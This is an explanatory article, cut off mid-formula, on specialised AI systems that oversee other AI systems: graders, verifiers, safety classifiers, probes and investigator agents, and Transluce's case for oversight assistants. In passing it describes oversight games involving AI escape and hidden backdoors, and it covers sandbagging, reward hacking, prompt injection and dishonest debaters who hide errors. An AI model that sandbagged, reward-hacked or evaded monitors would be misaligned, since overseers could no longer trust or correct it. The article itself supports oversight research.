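# Specialised AI systems as overseers of other AI systems

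## What a specialised overseer is

A specialised overseer is an AI system trained for one supervisory job over other AI systems, such as grading their answers, checking the steps of a proof, screening requests or searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Developers build such systems because AI models produce far more text, code and actions than people can review, and because people often cannot tell whether a difficult answer is right. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and tested a simple remedy in which a person works through questions with a general chat assistant. A specialised overseer is a different remedy, built in the hope that skill at checking can advance ahead of general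 capability.

One example is a small model trained to grade mathematical proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts mark more than 5,000 proofs by six large language models as correct or incorrect. They then used 1,733 of the marked proofs to train a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to reproduce the experts' verdicts. On 292 proofs of problems absent from the training data, the majority of five verdicts from the small model matched the human mark 88.1% of the time, up from 71.3% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from Google, also scored 88.1%. The corpus includes 878 proofs by Gemini, so the small model was grading a far larger model's work about as well as the larger model could.

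The researchers also gave the small model 560 undergraduate-level proofs, which they had almost entirely kept out of its training. Its score fell to 77.0%, and its lead over the untrained version shrank from about 17 points to under 5. Gemini's score also fell, to 76.7%, so the material probably explains some of the drop, though the score of OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed.

If the proof grader is given a legal argument, it will return a verdict in the usual format, which doesn't show that the verdict is less reliable. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *VersaPRM*, using a model trained only on mathematical data to score each step of a solution. They generated 16 solutions to each exam question, then compared a simple majority vote over the final answers with a vote weighted by the model's scores. The weighting raised accuracy by 4.80 percentage points in mathematics.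 In law it raised accuracy by 0.35 points on fewer than 150 questions, which is hard to distinguish from no gain.

### Overseer, supervised system, domain

An overseer is any system, specialised or not, that grades, checks, screens or investigates the behaviour of another AI system, called the supervised system. The overseer's domain is the range of questions, answers, formats and hazards that its training data cover. The proof grader's domain is mostly high-school competition problems, with answers in the style of the six models that wrote the training proofs.

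Distribution shift is a difference between the data an overseer was trained on and the data it receives in use. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the input into a distribution of questions, Q, and a distribution of responses, R. An overseer that compares two responses to one question receives inputs from Q × R × R. Either distribution can change. Replacing olympiad problems with undergraduate ones changes Q. A new version of the supervised system changes R even if users keep asking the same questions, so an overseer can end up outside its domain without anyone giving it a new task.

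### The main kinds

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which serves as the training signal for another model. Many reward models are language models with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Others write out an assessment first and derive the score from it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the single-number type takes little compute to run and often performs well on familiar data, but doesn't explain why one answer scores higher than another.

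A judge is a language model that reads a question with one or more responses and returns a rating or a preference. In the most common arrangement, it receives a question Q and two responses, R₁ and R₂, and returns a verdict V with an optional written explanation C. Singh and colleagues write this as (Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V). Because "judge" describes a format rather than a job, a judge whose verdicts are used in training is also a reward model.

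A verifier decides whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct. The simplest kind compares a final answer with a reference answer. Fixed rules can often do this. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers as sources of training signal, and found little difference when the answers were numbers or simple expressions but a large difference when they were more complex mathematical objects. A step verifier, also known as a process reward model, gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1. To get a single score for the whole solution, Zeng and colleagues took the lowest step score in the experiment above, so one bad step was enough to give the solution a low score.

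A safety classifier reads a request, an output or a proposed action and labels it allowed or not allowed, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold the operator has set. An activation probe instead reads the supervised system's activations, the intermediate numbers that system computes on the way to its output, and estimates whether some property is present, such as a harmful topic. A probe adds very little computation because the supervised system has already computed those numbers.

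An investigator reads a description of an unwanted behaviour and the supervised system's replies to its attempts so far, then returns inputs that elicit the behaviour. A person or a judge can then inspect these examples.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle are a borderline case of a specialised overseer. They read a proof written in a formal language and accept or reject it by fixed logical rules. They learn nothing from examples, so they have no training domain to fall outside of. However, someone must first state the theorem correctly and write the proof in that language. This was a severe restriction in 2025, when Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best formal prover they considered solved under 19% of a set of Putnam competition problems, while Gemini's ordinary written proofs were correct for almost 83% of a subset. The restriction has loosened since. Anthropic now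 reports that its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days.

### Counting errors

An overseer that answers yes or no can give a false positive, answering yes when the truth is no, or a false negative, answering no when the truth is yes. Which error is dangerous depends on what "yes" means, and this causes a good deal of confusion in the literature. For a proof verifier, yes means "valid", so a false positive lets a broken proof through. For a safety classifier, yes normally means "harmful", so a false negative lets something harmful through.

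Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the figure papers most often report, but it can mislead. Only 36% of the 292 test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus were correct, so a program that rejected every proof would have been 64% accurate. GPT-4.1, with a single attempt per proof, scored 61.4%.

Accuracy also doesn't show how a model's errors divide between rejecting valid work and accepting invalid work. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs in advanced mathematics, with expert verdicts, and asked general models to check them. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model, rejected only 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 invalid ones. Their totals of 207 and 268 errors give fairly close accuracies, roughly 77% and 70%, even though the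 second model accepted more than twice as many invalid proofs.

For this reason the paper reports two rates, the share of valid proofs accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of invalid proofs rejected (the true negative rate, TNR), and combines them in a harmonic mean:

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

The harmonic mean stays low if either rate is low, so a verifier that accepts every proof scores zero. Kong and colleagues then trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a dedicated proof verifier. On 94 proofs held back from training, the finished system accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. That gave it a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The sample is small, but the 11.5-point gap is large.

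In the last step in building that system, the verifier reads each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes every time. This raised the rejection of invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% but lowered the acceptance of valid ones from 81.4% to 79.4%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the verdicts are used for.

### Three uses, three prices for the same mistake

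An overseer can supply a training signal. The supervised system produces answers, the overseer scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Random scoring errors partly cancel out over many examples, but if the overseer consistently rewards a kind of mistake, the supervised system learns to repeat it.

Some faults matter less when a grader is used for training. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs, chose its grader by comparing scores normalised within each problem, because the training depends on which of several attempts at a problem is better. A grader that was one mark too harsh on every attempt would lose nothing by this measure. The judge with the best test score also does not necessarily produce the best model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model that learned from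 a specially trained judge peaked at 803 on the paper's Elo scale, a rating of relative quality, but had fallen to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a model that learned from the off-the-shelf version of the same judge stood at 542.

Overseers also screen the supervised system while it is in operation. Each missed case lets one harmful request or action through, and each false alarm turns away one legitimate user. Screening is difficult because harmful cases are rare. In a hypothetical but plausible example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false even though it classifies about 99% of requests correctly.

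Screening can also mean choosing the best of several candidate answers before a user receives one. A yes-or-no verdict works poorly here because it cannot rank the answers that pass. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared the two methods, yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores, using 16 candidate proofs per problem. A yes-or-no evaluator picked proofs worth an average of 2.48 marks out of 7, while a grader using the full scale from 0 to 7 picked proofs worth 4.14. Perfect human selection would have reached 4.62.

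The remaining use is auditing before release, when a developer or an outside tester looks for bad behaviour in a finished model. A reviewer can rule out a false alarm in a few hours by running the reported input again and looking at the result. A miss is much worse, because the behaviour reaches every user of the released model and the developer may count the clean audit as evidence that the model is safe.

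### Neighbouring arrangements

The closest alternative to a specialised overseer is a general-purpose overseer, a broadly capable model that a developer prompts to supervise. It needs no new training data, and its broad knowledge can matter more than training for the job. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how often judges and reward models chose the better of two answers to legal questions, across 1,331 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, when prompted, chose correctly 86.85% of the time, compared with 78.25% for the best purpose-trained reward model. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size, because none of the purpose-trained models exceeded 8 billion parameters. At equal size, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B did slightly better than the ordinary Qwen3-8B when prompted, scoring 78.14% against 75.69%.

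Prompting can partly specialise a general model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller general models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones at checking proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. The paper concluded that the smaller models had the mathematical ability, but that general judging prompts did not reliably bring it out.

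Specialising in a subject differs from specialising in overseeing work on that subject. LegalOne-8B, a language model for legal work, scored 74.68% in the test by Huang and colleagues, slightly below the ordinary Qwen3-8B. In mathematics, Kong and colleagues similarly found that skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly (0.21) with the overall quality of checking across 11 models, although the better provers were clearly better at rejecting invalid proofs.

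Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of how to improve a strong model with supervision from a weaker one that is worse at the task. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the intended skill without copying its supervisor's errors. Developers intend a specialised overseer, by contrast, to be good at checking, though it may be small and weak at nearly everything else. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human or a weaker model. This method relies on each debater to expose the flaws in the other's case, whereas a specialised overseer relies on what it learned in training.

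The boundary between specialised and general-purpose overseers is the least sharp of these. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classes the prompted judge as a kind of reward model, which developers can specialise by training it on further data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a borderline case. Its developers turned Qwen3-235B, a general model, into a reward model using reinforcement learning on human preferences and synthetic safety examples. Its scores on two public tests of judging rose steadily during training.

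The result is a specialised overseer by the definition above, because its developers trained it for a supervisory task. But it began with the broad knowledge of a general model, and its preference data cover far more than olympiad proofs. Specialisation is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much supervisory training a model has had and how narrow that training was. It is also harder to say where the domain of a model trained this way ends. If its general training covered contract law thoroughly but its preference data contained hardly any, it would have the legal knowledge but little training in telling a good legal answer from a bad one.

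## The argument that oversight can outpace general capability

In early 2026 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the non-profit research organisation Transluce, argued that people need not wait for better general models to get better oversight. Developers could train what he calls oversight assistants, specialised overseers that are superhuman at helping people understand and check other AI systems but not at anything else. His argument runs as follows:

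1. Oversight by people does not scale. As AI systems become more capable, their errors become harder for people to detect.
2. General models will not solve this in time. A general model prompted to supervise becomes a superhuman overseer only when it is superhuman generally, and that is too late.
3. AI capability is uneven, and it has grown fastest where training data are most plentiful, as in code and mathematics.
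4. Most oversight tasks are self-verifiable, meaning that a solution is hard to find but fairly easy to check once found. Training on such tasks can therefore generate its own data.
5. Developers can therefore partly decouple skill at oversight from general capability by training models on large amounts of oversight data.

As direct evidence, Steinhardt cites an 8-billion-parameter model that Transluce trained to describe what activates individual neurons in a network. It did this better than GPT-4. This shows that skill at one oversight task can be decoupled from general capability, though the comparison is with a general model that is now old. Whether the same is possible for oversight more broadly depends on the argument's premises.

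### The limits of human review

The claim about human oversight is the easiest to accept. According to Steinhardt, a single collection of records of AI agents at work can contain 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 20,000 hours, or ten working years, to read it. People can read a sample instead and find the common faults, but they will usually miss a fault that occurs in one record out of 100,000.

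Some questions would remain open even if people could read everything. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a follow-up to Steinhardt's argument, gives examples such as whether a model has a hidden objective and whether its written reasoning determines its answer. Answering them requires changing the model or its input and measuring the effect.

But people still have to decide what counts as misbehaviour. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) pointed out that people find it hard to agree even on a definition of sycophancy, roughly the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Many behaviours have no accepted standard of good conduct, and a faster overseer doesn't resolve these disagreements.

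### Uneven capability and the supply of data

There is good evidence that a model's skill at a task can differ from its skill at overseeing that task. Kong and colleagues, for example, found a weak correlation between skill at writing proofs and skill at checking them. It is less clear how much oversight skill improves anyway as models become more capable in general.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this using four games between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, the Houdini. In the first, villagers try to identify a hidden mafia member. In the others, a judge decides which of two debaters is right, a reviewer looks for a backdoor (a hidden malfunction) in a program, and a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. Each model received an Elo rating for each role, from which the Guard's chance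 of winning follows:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 200-point advantage gives it 76%. The researchers then related these ratings to a rating of general capability, g. In their model, skill at a game is flat until general capability reaches a minimum, g₁, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again at a level g₂ where more intelligence no longer helps. In the middle region:

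E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

E₁ is the rating at the lower plateau, and α is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general capability. Guards improved with general capability in all four games, but only slightly in the search for backdoors.

This counts against any strong claim that oversight skill and general capability are independent. But all the Guards were general models working from prompts, so the experiment shows how oversight skill grows when nobody trains for it. A successful specialist would have a higher oversight rating than the trend predicts for its general capability.

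Steinhardt expects data to let oversight outpace general capability, and data about AI systems are plentiful. Transluce plans to write about 100,000 small programs, each an experiment on a supervised system, and run each of them on about 10,000 inputs. That would produce a billion records containing roughly a trillion tokens. There is some evidence that more data help. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations improved as their training data became larger and more varied.

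The data must also train the right skill. When other researchers tested activation oracles, the oracles showed some signal on tasks close to their training but were of little use on safety tasks (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*). A later abstract of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, explains many of the apparent successes. Most of the training had consisted of predicting the text near a given activation, so an oracle could answer by paraphrasing that text without reading anything deeper in the model's state. The training data were abundant because text prediction is easy to score, but the oracles mostly learned to predict text.

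An overseer may also need access that no amount of data can replace. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", an extra role trained into the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's weights (its learned parameters) and answers questions about what the model has done or will do. On five tests outside its training data, including tests for sycophancy and lying under pressure, its average AUROC was 0.907. AUROC is the chance that an overseer scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing yields 0.5. Two larger models that were trained on the same data but did not share Qwen3.6-27B's weights scored 0.684 and 0.647.

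### Tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check

One of Steinhardt's examples of a self-verifiable task is finding a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program. Such a situation may take a long time to find, but it is easy to confirm. A language model can often confirm it, so every attempt gets an automatic score that can be used for training. Steinhardt attributes the recent rapid progress in mathematics and coding to tasks with this structure.

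Steinhardt divides oversight questions into what happened, what could have happened and why it happened. One example is enough to show that something could happen. A researcher can test a claim about why something happened by varying the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Summaries of what happened are harder to check, because a reader can't see what a summary leaves out. Steinhardt proposes comparing rival summaries, since a better one would expose the omission, but this works only if some system has found the missing fact and included it in its summary.

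A single example proves that a model can misbehave. Someone deciding whether to release the model wants to know whether bad behaviour can be ruled out, but a failed search shows only that a particular searcher found nothing with a particular amount of effort.

A self-verifiable task also generates no useful data if the search never succeeds. Schwettmann reports that the training signal was sparse for very rare behaviours, so Transluce developed a smoother score that also rewards attempts that get closer. In its newer plan, Transluce expects the success rate on hard search tasks to stay at zero throughout the first stage and will look for progress in the smoother score instead.

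A more serious objection, raised in the discussion of Steinhardt's argument, is that people may not be able to verify an overseer's answer even when it is right, which would leave no dependable signal to train on. Some reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the intended task, are subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, can also be hard to confirm, especially in safety research, where a mediocre result may look just like an honest failure.

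Steinhardt replied that these properties will hopefully reduce to simpler, verifiable ones. A sufficiently capable assistant could understand each of these and how they fit together, and so follow reasoning that nobody can check directly.

Transluce's follow-up shows what such a reduction might look like for sandbagging. The overseer has to find kinds of task that the supervised system does worse when they are labelled as safety evaluations. To test a given kind, a program prompts a language model to write 20 tasks of that kind, and the supervised system does each task once with the label and once without. A judge, Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the labelled answers score more than 1.5 points lower on average.

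Every step is easy to run, but the result answers the original question only if the program defines sandbagging well. A model that holds back on safety research whether or not it sees the label would show no gap. The judge also has to notice when an answer is worse. A flaw subtle enough to fool an expert will probably fool Qwen3-32B too, so the problem raised in the objection also applies to the judge, which was supposed to be one of the simple parts.

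Transluce hypothesises that programs of this kind can express every "well-defined" oversight question, and says that the resulting training data can never be wrong because they record what happened when the program ran. The data do accurately record the program's output, but the program may measure the wrong thing. The hypothesis is also difficult to refute, because a defender can always say that a question nobody has managed to turn into a program was not "well-defined".

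Even with good definitions, combining judgements about the parts is a problem because errors accumulate. Suppose a property breaks down into 100 parts and an overseer judges each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It will get all 100 right only about 37% of the time. If one wrong judgement is enough to overturn the conclusion, the overseer will be unreliable on the property as a whole despite its accuracy on each part.

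Research on debate found a worse version of this problem. *Debate update*, a report on experiments with human debaters and judges, found that a dishonest debater can often hide a fatal error by splitting an easy question into many hard subclaims. The opponent cannot find the false subclaim even when he knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different protocol, in which the opponent assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the first debater must pick one and say whether its probability is too high or too low.

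The comparison with Steinhardt's proposal is imperfect, because in debate a dishonest party chooses how to divide the question, whereas an overseer's developers would choose the division. But the developers do not choose how the supervised system divides its work. A long program could have a flaw that depends on interactions among many harmless-looking functions, and checking each function separately would not reveal it.

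### How long a specialist keeps its lead

Steinhardt says that general models will become superhuman overseers only when they are superhuman generally. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that capability is uneven, because a general model could then be better or worse at oversight than at other tasks. Large developers can also train their general models on the same self-verifiable tasks, so the premise is partly a prediction that they will not put enough effort into that training.

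Results from 2026 give some reason to doubt that prediction. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, looked for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. The measure was the share of the performance gap that each method recovered:

PGR = (strong model's score after weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

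Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work on existing methods. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic had also chosen a problem with a single objective score, and improving a supervision method is different from supervising. Even so, a general model outperformed people at one piece of oversight research without being superhuman in general.

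Extending the straight-line model from Engels and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how long a specialist's lead might last. Suppose specialised training adds δ points to an overseer's rating, while prompted general models gain α points for each point of general progress. The general models then catch up after δ/α points of general progress. A 200-point lead would last for 200 points of general progress if α is 1, but 800 if α is 0.25. Engels and colleagues did not test trained specialists, but this extension suggests that specialists would keep their lead longest on tasks such as finding backdoors, where general progress improved overseers' ratings only slightly.

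The observer trained on Qwen3.6-27B allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers also prompted a more capable outside model to judge the same transcripts. The observer scored 0.907 on average and the outside model 0.828. When both reasoned before stating a probability, the observer's score fell and the two were nearly equal, at 0.822 and 0.823. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests that the drop came mainly from the answer format, since a stated probability is coarser than the internal probabilities used in the first comparison. Some of the tests were small, with only 40 cases for reward hacking. Part of the observer's advantage apparently comes from sharing the supervised system's weights, and an outside model would not gain that part by becoming more capable.

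On some tasks, general models have already overtaken specialists. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested whether AI agents know when to use a specialist model, and included one such task, where the right decision was to ignore the specialist. That task did not involve oversight, but the comparisons in the previous section are mixed too. A trained proof verifier beat GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.7 beat every purpose-trained reward model on legal answers.

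If general models overtake a specialist overseer, oversight need not get worse, since a developer can switch to the better overseer. The danger is that by the time general models are excellent overseers, the systems they oversee will be equally advanced. A specialist that stays ahead for a year or two could still be valuable if people use that time to find faults in the next models, but its developers would probably have to keep retraining it.

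### One task and the whole of oversight

If all the premises hold, a developer can make an overseer superhuman at a task with plentiful data and a reliable check, but that overseer may not be superhuman at oversight as a whole. Steinhardt asks three questions about each of a model's behaviour, internal representations and training data, which makes nine kinds of oversight task. Describing neurons falls under one of them, and finding inputs that cause bad behaviour falls under another.

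Getting from there to a general oversight assistant is possible only if practice on some tasks improves performance on others. Transluce treats this as unproven. It plans to start with individual tasks, then train a model on about 100 together to see whether each benefits from the others, and later test the model on practical questions without further training for them.

An overseer can also succeed at one task without giving people the information they need to act on the result. An investigator may find a situation in which a model encourages self-harm, but Schwettmann notes that this does not show how likely the situation is in real use. Estimating that likelihood requires data from real users or realistic simulations of them. A developer with a hundred such findings and no estimate of their frequency would struggle to decide which to fix first.

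Safety classifiers have the same limit in a different form. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested several that sort content by a fixed list of hazards. The list had no category for prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material an AI agent reads take over its behaviour. Making the classifiers more accurate on the listed categories would not have added the missing one.

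Steinhardt proposes a broader measure of success, based on whether a person can accurately answer probing questions about the supervised system after using the assistant. This is closer to what people want from oversight. But somebody has to know the correct answers, and he leaves open how to evaluate an assistant where human judgement is unreliable.

### Oversight outside the large laboratories

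Steinhardt also wants decoupling for an institutional reason. If good oversight required the most capable general models, only the companies that build them could do it well, and they have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own products. Smaller specialised models, if they are enough, would let universities, non-profits and public bodies do serious oversight without joining the race to build more capable systems. Transluce is one attempt at this, and has shared 14 of its models openly on Hugging Face.

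The argument depends on specialists staying cheap. *Exstill* (2026), a report from a chip maker with an interest in promoting small models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. In a 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt described a cheap system built from 8-billion-parameter models. By September 2026, Steinhardt had reported training oversight assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters (*Oversight Foundation Models*, 2026). Small models may still be good enough for many jobs, but if the hardest jobs need a trillion parameters, few outside bodies could afford to train the overseer.

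These projects also rely on the large companies' models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the question-and-answer pairs for the observer's first stage of training, and many of Transluce's example programs use Claude Opus 4.8 to write test cases or judge the results. If those models consistently miss some kind of problem, a nominally independent overseer could miss it too.

Outsiders also need access to the systems they want to examine, however little an overseer costs. The observer has to share the supervised system's weights, and several experiments Transluce proposes involve reading or altering activations, or training the supervised system further. Outsiders can do all this with a model whose weights are public, but with a closed model they can usually only send inputs and read the replies, unless its developer allows more.

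## How specialised overseers are trained, and how well they do at their task

Developers train most specialised overseers with some version of the same loop:

1. They choose a narrow question whose answer a program can check, such as which words make a particular neuron respond.
2. A model generates many candidate answers.
3. An automatic check scores each candidate.
4. The developers train the overseer on the results, either by having it imitate the best candidates or by rewarding it according to the score.
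5. They repeat the process with the improved overseer, which now generates better candidates.

If only one in 50 of a model's answers is good, a developer can find it by generating 50 and checking them all, but that search takes just as much computation every time. After training on thousands of good answers found this way, the model needs far fewer attempts. The check is the weak point, because training rewards any answer that passes, even a wrong one. It therefore matters what the check measures and what else could raise the score.

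### Describing neurons

A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, for each token the model reads. Some neurons respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as terms from reinforcement learning, and knowing what a neuron responds to can help a researcher trace an odd answer to its cause. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to describe the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

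They ran the supervised system on a large collection of chats and web pages, and kept the excerpts on which each neuron's activation was most extreme. A language model called the explainer read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most strongly activating words marked, and wrote a description. Another model, the simulator, then read the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions, s, and the real activations, a:

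r = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

Here cov is the covariance and the two σ are standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they barely follow the activations. Of the 25 new excerpts, 20 had the strongest activations and 5 were chosen at random. The random excerpts lower the score of descriptions broad enough to fit almost any text.

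One neuron responded to word fragments such as the "ab" in "stab". A candidate description that listed such fragments scored 0.86. Another, about technical information and official documents, scored 0.01 and predicts almost nothing about the neuron's activity, though it sounds more like something a neuron might represent.

GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost general model from OpenAI, first wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best one for each neuron. The tuned version then wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and the researchers used the best one for each of 8,000 neurons to train an explainer built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The untuned GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the tuned version's results with 50. The 8-billion-parameter explainer did slightly better than the tuned GPT-4o-mini.

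Steinhardt cites this explainer as better than GPT-4, but the direct comparison by Choi and colleagues was with GPT-4o-mini. Bills and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4 to describe neurons, with an average score of 0.151. They described neurons in a different model, GPT-2, and scored the descriptions on different text, so their scores are not comparable with those of Choi and colleagues. The experiment by Choi and colleagues shows that training makes a small model much better at describing neurons, but it is weaker evidence that a small specialist can beat a far larger general model.

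A human expert, chosen for writing the best-scoring descriptions among four candidates, described 100 neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score. The expert's descriptions scored 0.55 on average, while those from the tuned GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.61 and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. However, the model had 25 attempts at each neuron, and the expert had about three. The scores are correlations, and even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so many of these descriptions are far from complete.

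The difference in cost is much larger than the difference in quality. Describing and scoring every neuron cost about $21,000, or less than five cents each. The expert, at 3.6 minutes per neuron, would need about 27,500 hours for the same job.

The ground truth is reliable because activations are recorded numbers that need no interpretation. But a description affects the score only through the simulator, which is a fine-tuned language model. The simulator can learn links between wording and activation that no human reader would make, and an explainer trained on its scores can learn to exploit them. To test this, Choi and colleagues rescored the descriptions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had not been trained as a simulator. The explainer still outscored the expert, by 0.38 to 0.34, but its lead was smaller. Steinhardt has acknowledged that some of this exploitation probably happens,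 though the higher-scoring descriptions looked better in his spot checks.

A description can also score well despite being wrong about moderate activations, because most of the test excerpts come from the top of a neuron's activation range. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on those moderate activations. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that asking for a single description of such a neuron produces a vague generalisation.

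### Searching for bad behaviour

An investigator has a larger space to search because it could send the supervised system almost any text. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a desired response and write a prompt likely to produce it. A trained investigator applies what it learned in earlier searches to new ones, rather than starting from scratch for each response.

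Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but examples to train on are easy to collect by running prompts and recording the responses. In one experiment, researchers collected a million such pairs and began by training the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. After this stage, the investigator wrote prompts on the right subject, but they often failed to produce the exact response.

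The next stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs in which one item is better than the other. The investigator writes several prompts for the same response, and the better prompt is the one that makes the supervised system more likely to give that response. This raised the success of the average prompt, but the investigator's prompts became repetitive, often just asking the system to repeat the desired text. Their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 0.90 to 0.40.

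To restore variety, the researchers ran the DPO stage several times and changed the reward after each run:

reward = log p(response | prompt) − λ log p_old(prompt | response)

The first term of the reward is high if the prompt works. The second subtracts from the reward if the investigators from earlier runs would probably have written the same prompt, so each run has to find a new approach. The researchers then combined the investigators from all the runs, a procedure equivalent to Frank–Wolfe, a standard optimisation method. The combined investigator had an entropy of 1.43. Its average prompt worked less well than the average prompt after one DPO run, but its best prompt out of several attempts worked better.

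Most behaviours that matter for oversight can't be specified as an exact response. For these, Li and colleagues described the behaviour in a rubric, and a judge estimated the probability that a response satisfied it. The investigator first searched for a response that the judge would accept, then for a prompt that would lead the supervised system to give such a response. Searching for the prompt directly worked much less well.

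The investigator had 25 attempts at each of 3,600 rubrics for common misconceptions and 3,804 rubrics for disturbed behaviour, the latter taken from a psychiatric manual. It succeeded on 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the disturbed behaviours. With training on reversed pairs alone, it succeeded on 81.7% and 75.5%, so the more elaborate stages added only 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points.

Anyone can confirm the supervised system's response by running the prompt again, but whether the response shows the behaviour is the judge's opinion. In both of these tests, the judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as the supervised system. In one published success, the prompt was a first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and the supervised system continued the story. This counted as eliciting the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, although many readers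 would call it fiction. For requests for harmful content, the researchers had to add a judge to the training reward because the investigator could otherwise score well with responses that were not really harmful.

### The propensity bound

If a prompt produces a behaviour only once in 10,000 responses, an investigator that samples 20 responses will nearly always get 20 failures. A prompt that is ten times better will usually give the same result. Transluce's smoother score for such rare behaviours is the propensity bound (PRBO). 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which presents the project, describes the PRBO as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

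The method uses a proposal model, q, to write responses that show the behaviour, so the investigator doesn't have to wait for the supervised system to produce one. The score then takes account of how unlikely the supervised system would be to write them. Transluce gives it as:

PRBO = E[log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ · Judge(r, x, y)]

Here x is a prompt, y is a proposed response, and r is the description of the behaviour. E is the average over prompts and responses drawn from the investigator's proposals.

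- **log p(y|x)** is the log of the probability that the supervised system would give this response to this prompt. It rewards prompts that make the behaviour come naturally, and a response that the supervised system would almost never write makes it very low.
- **−log q(y|x)** is high when the proposal model spreads its probability over many responses. Without this term, the proposal model could put all its effort into one convenient response.
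- **λ · Judge(r, x, y)** is the judge's score for the behaviour, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how much the behaviour counts against the other two terms.

The average of log p − log q is zero if the proposal model writes exactly as the supervised system does, and negative otherwise. It therefore works as a penalty for proposing responses that the supervised system would not give. The expression is a lower bound because, for any prompt,

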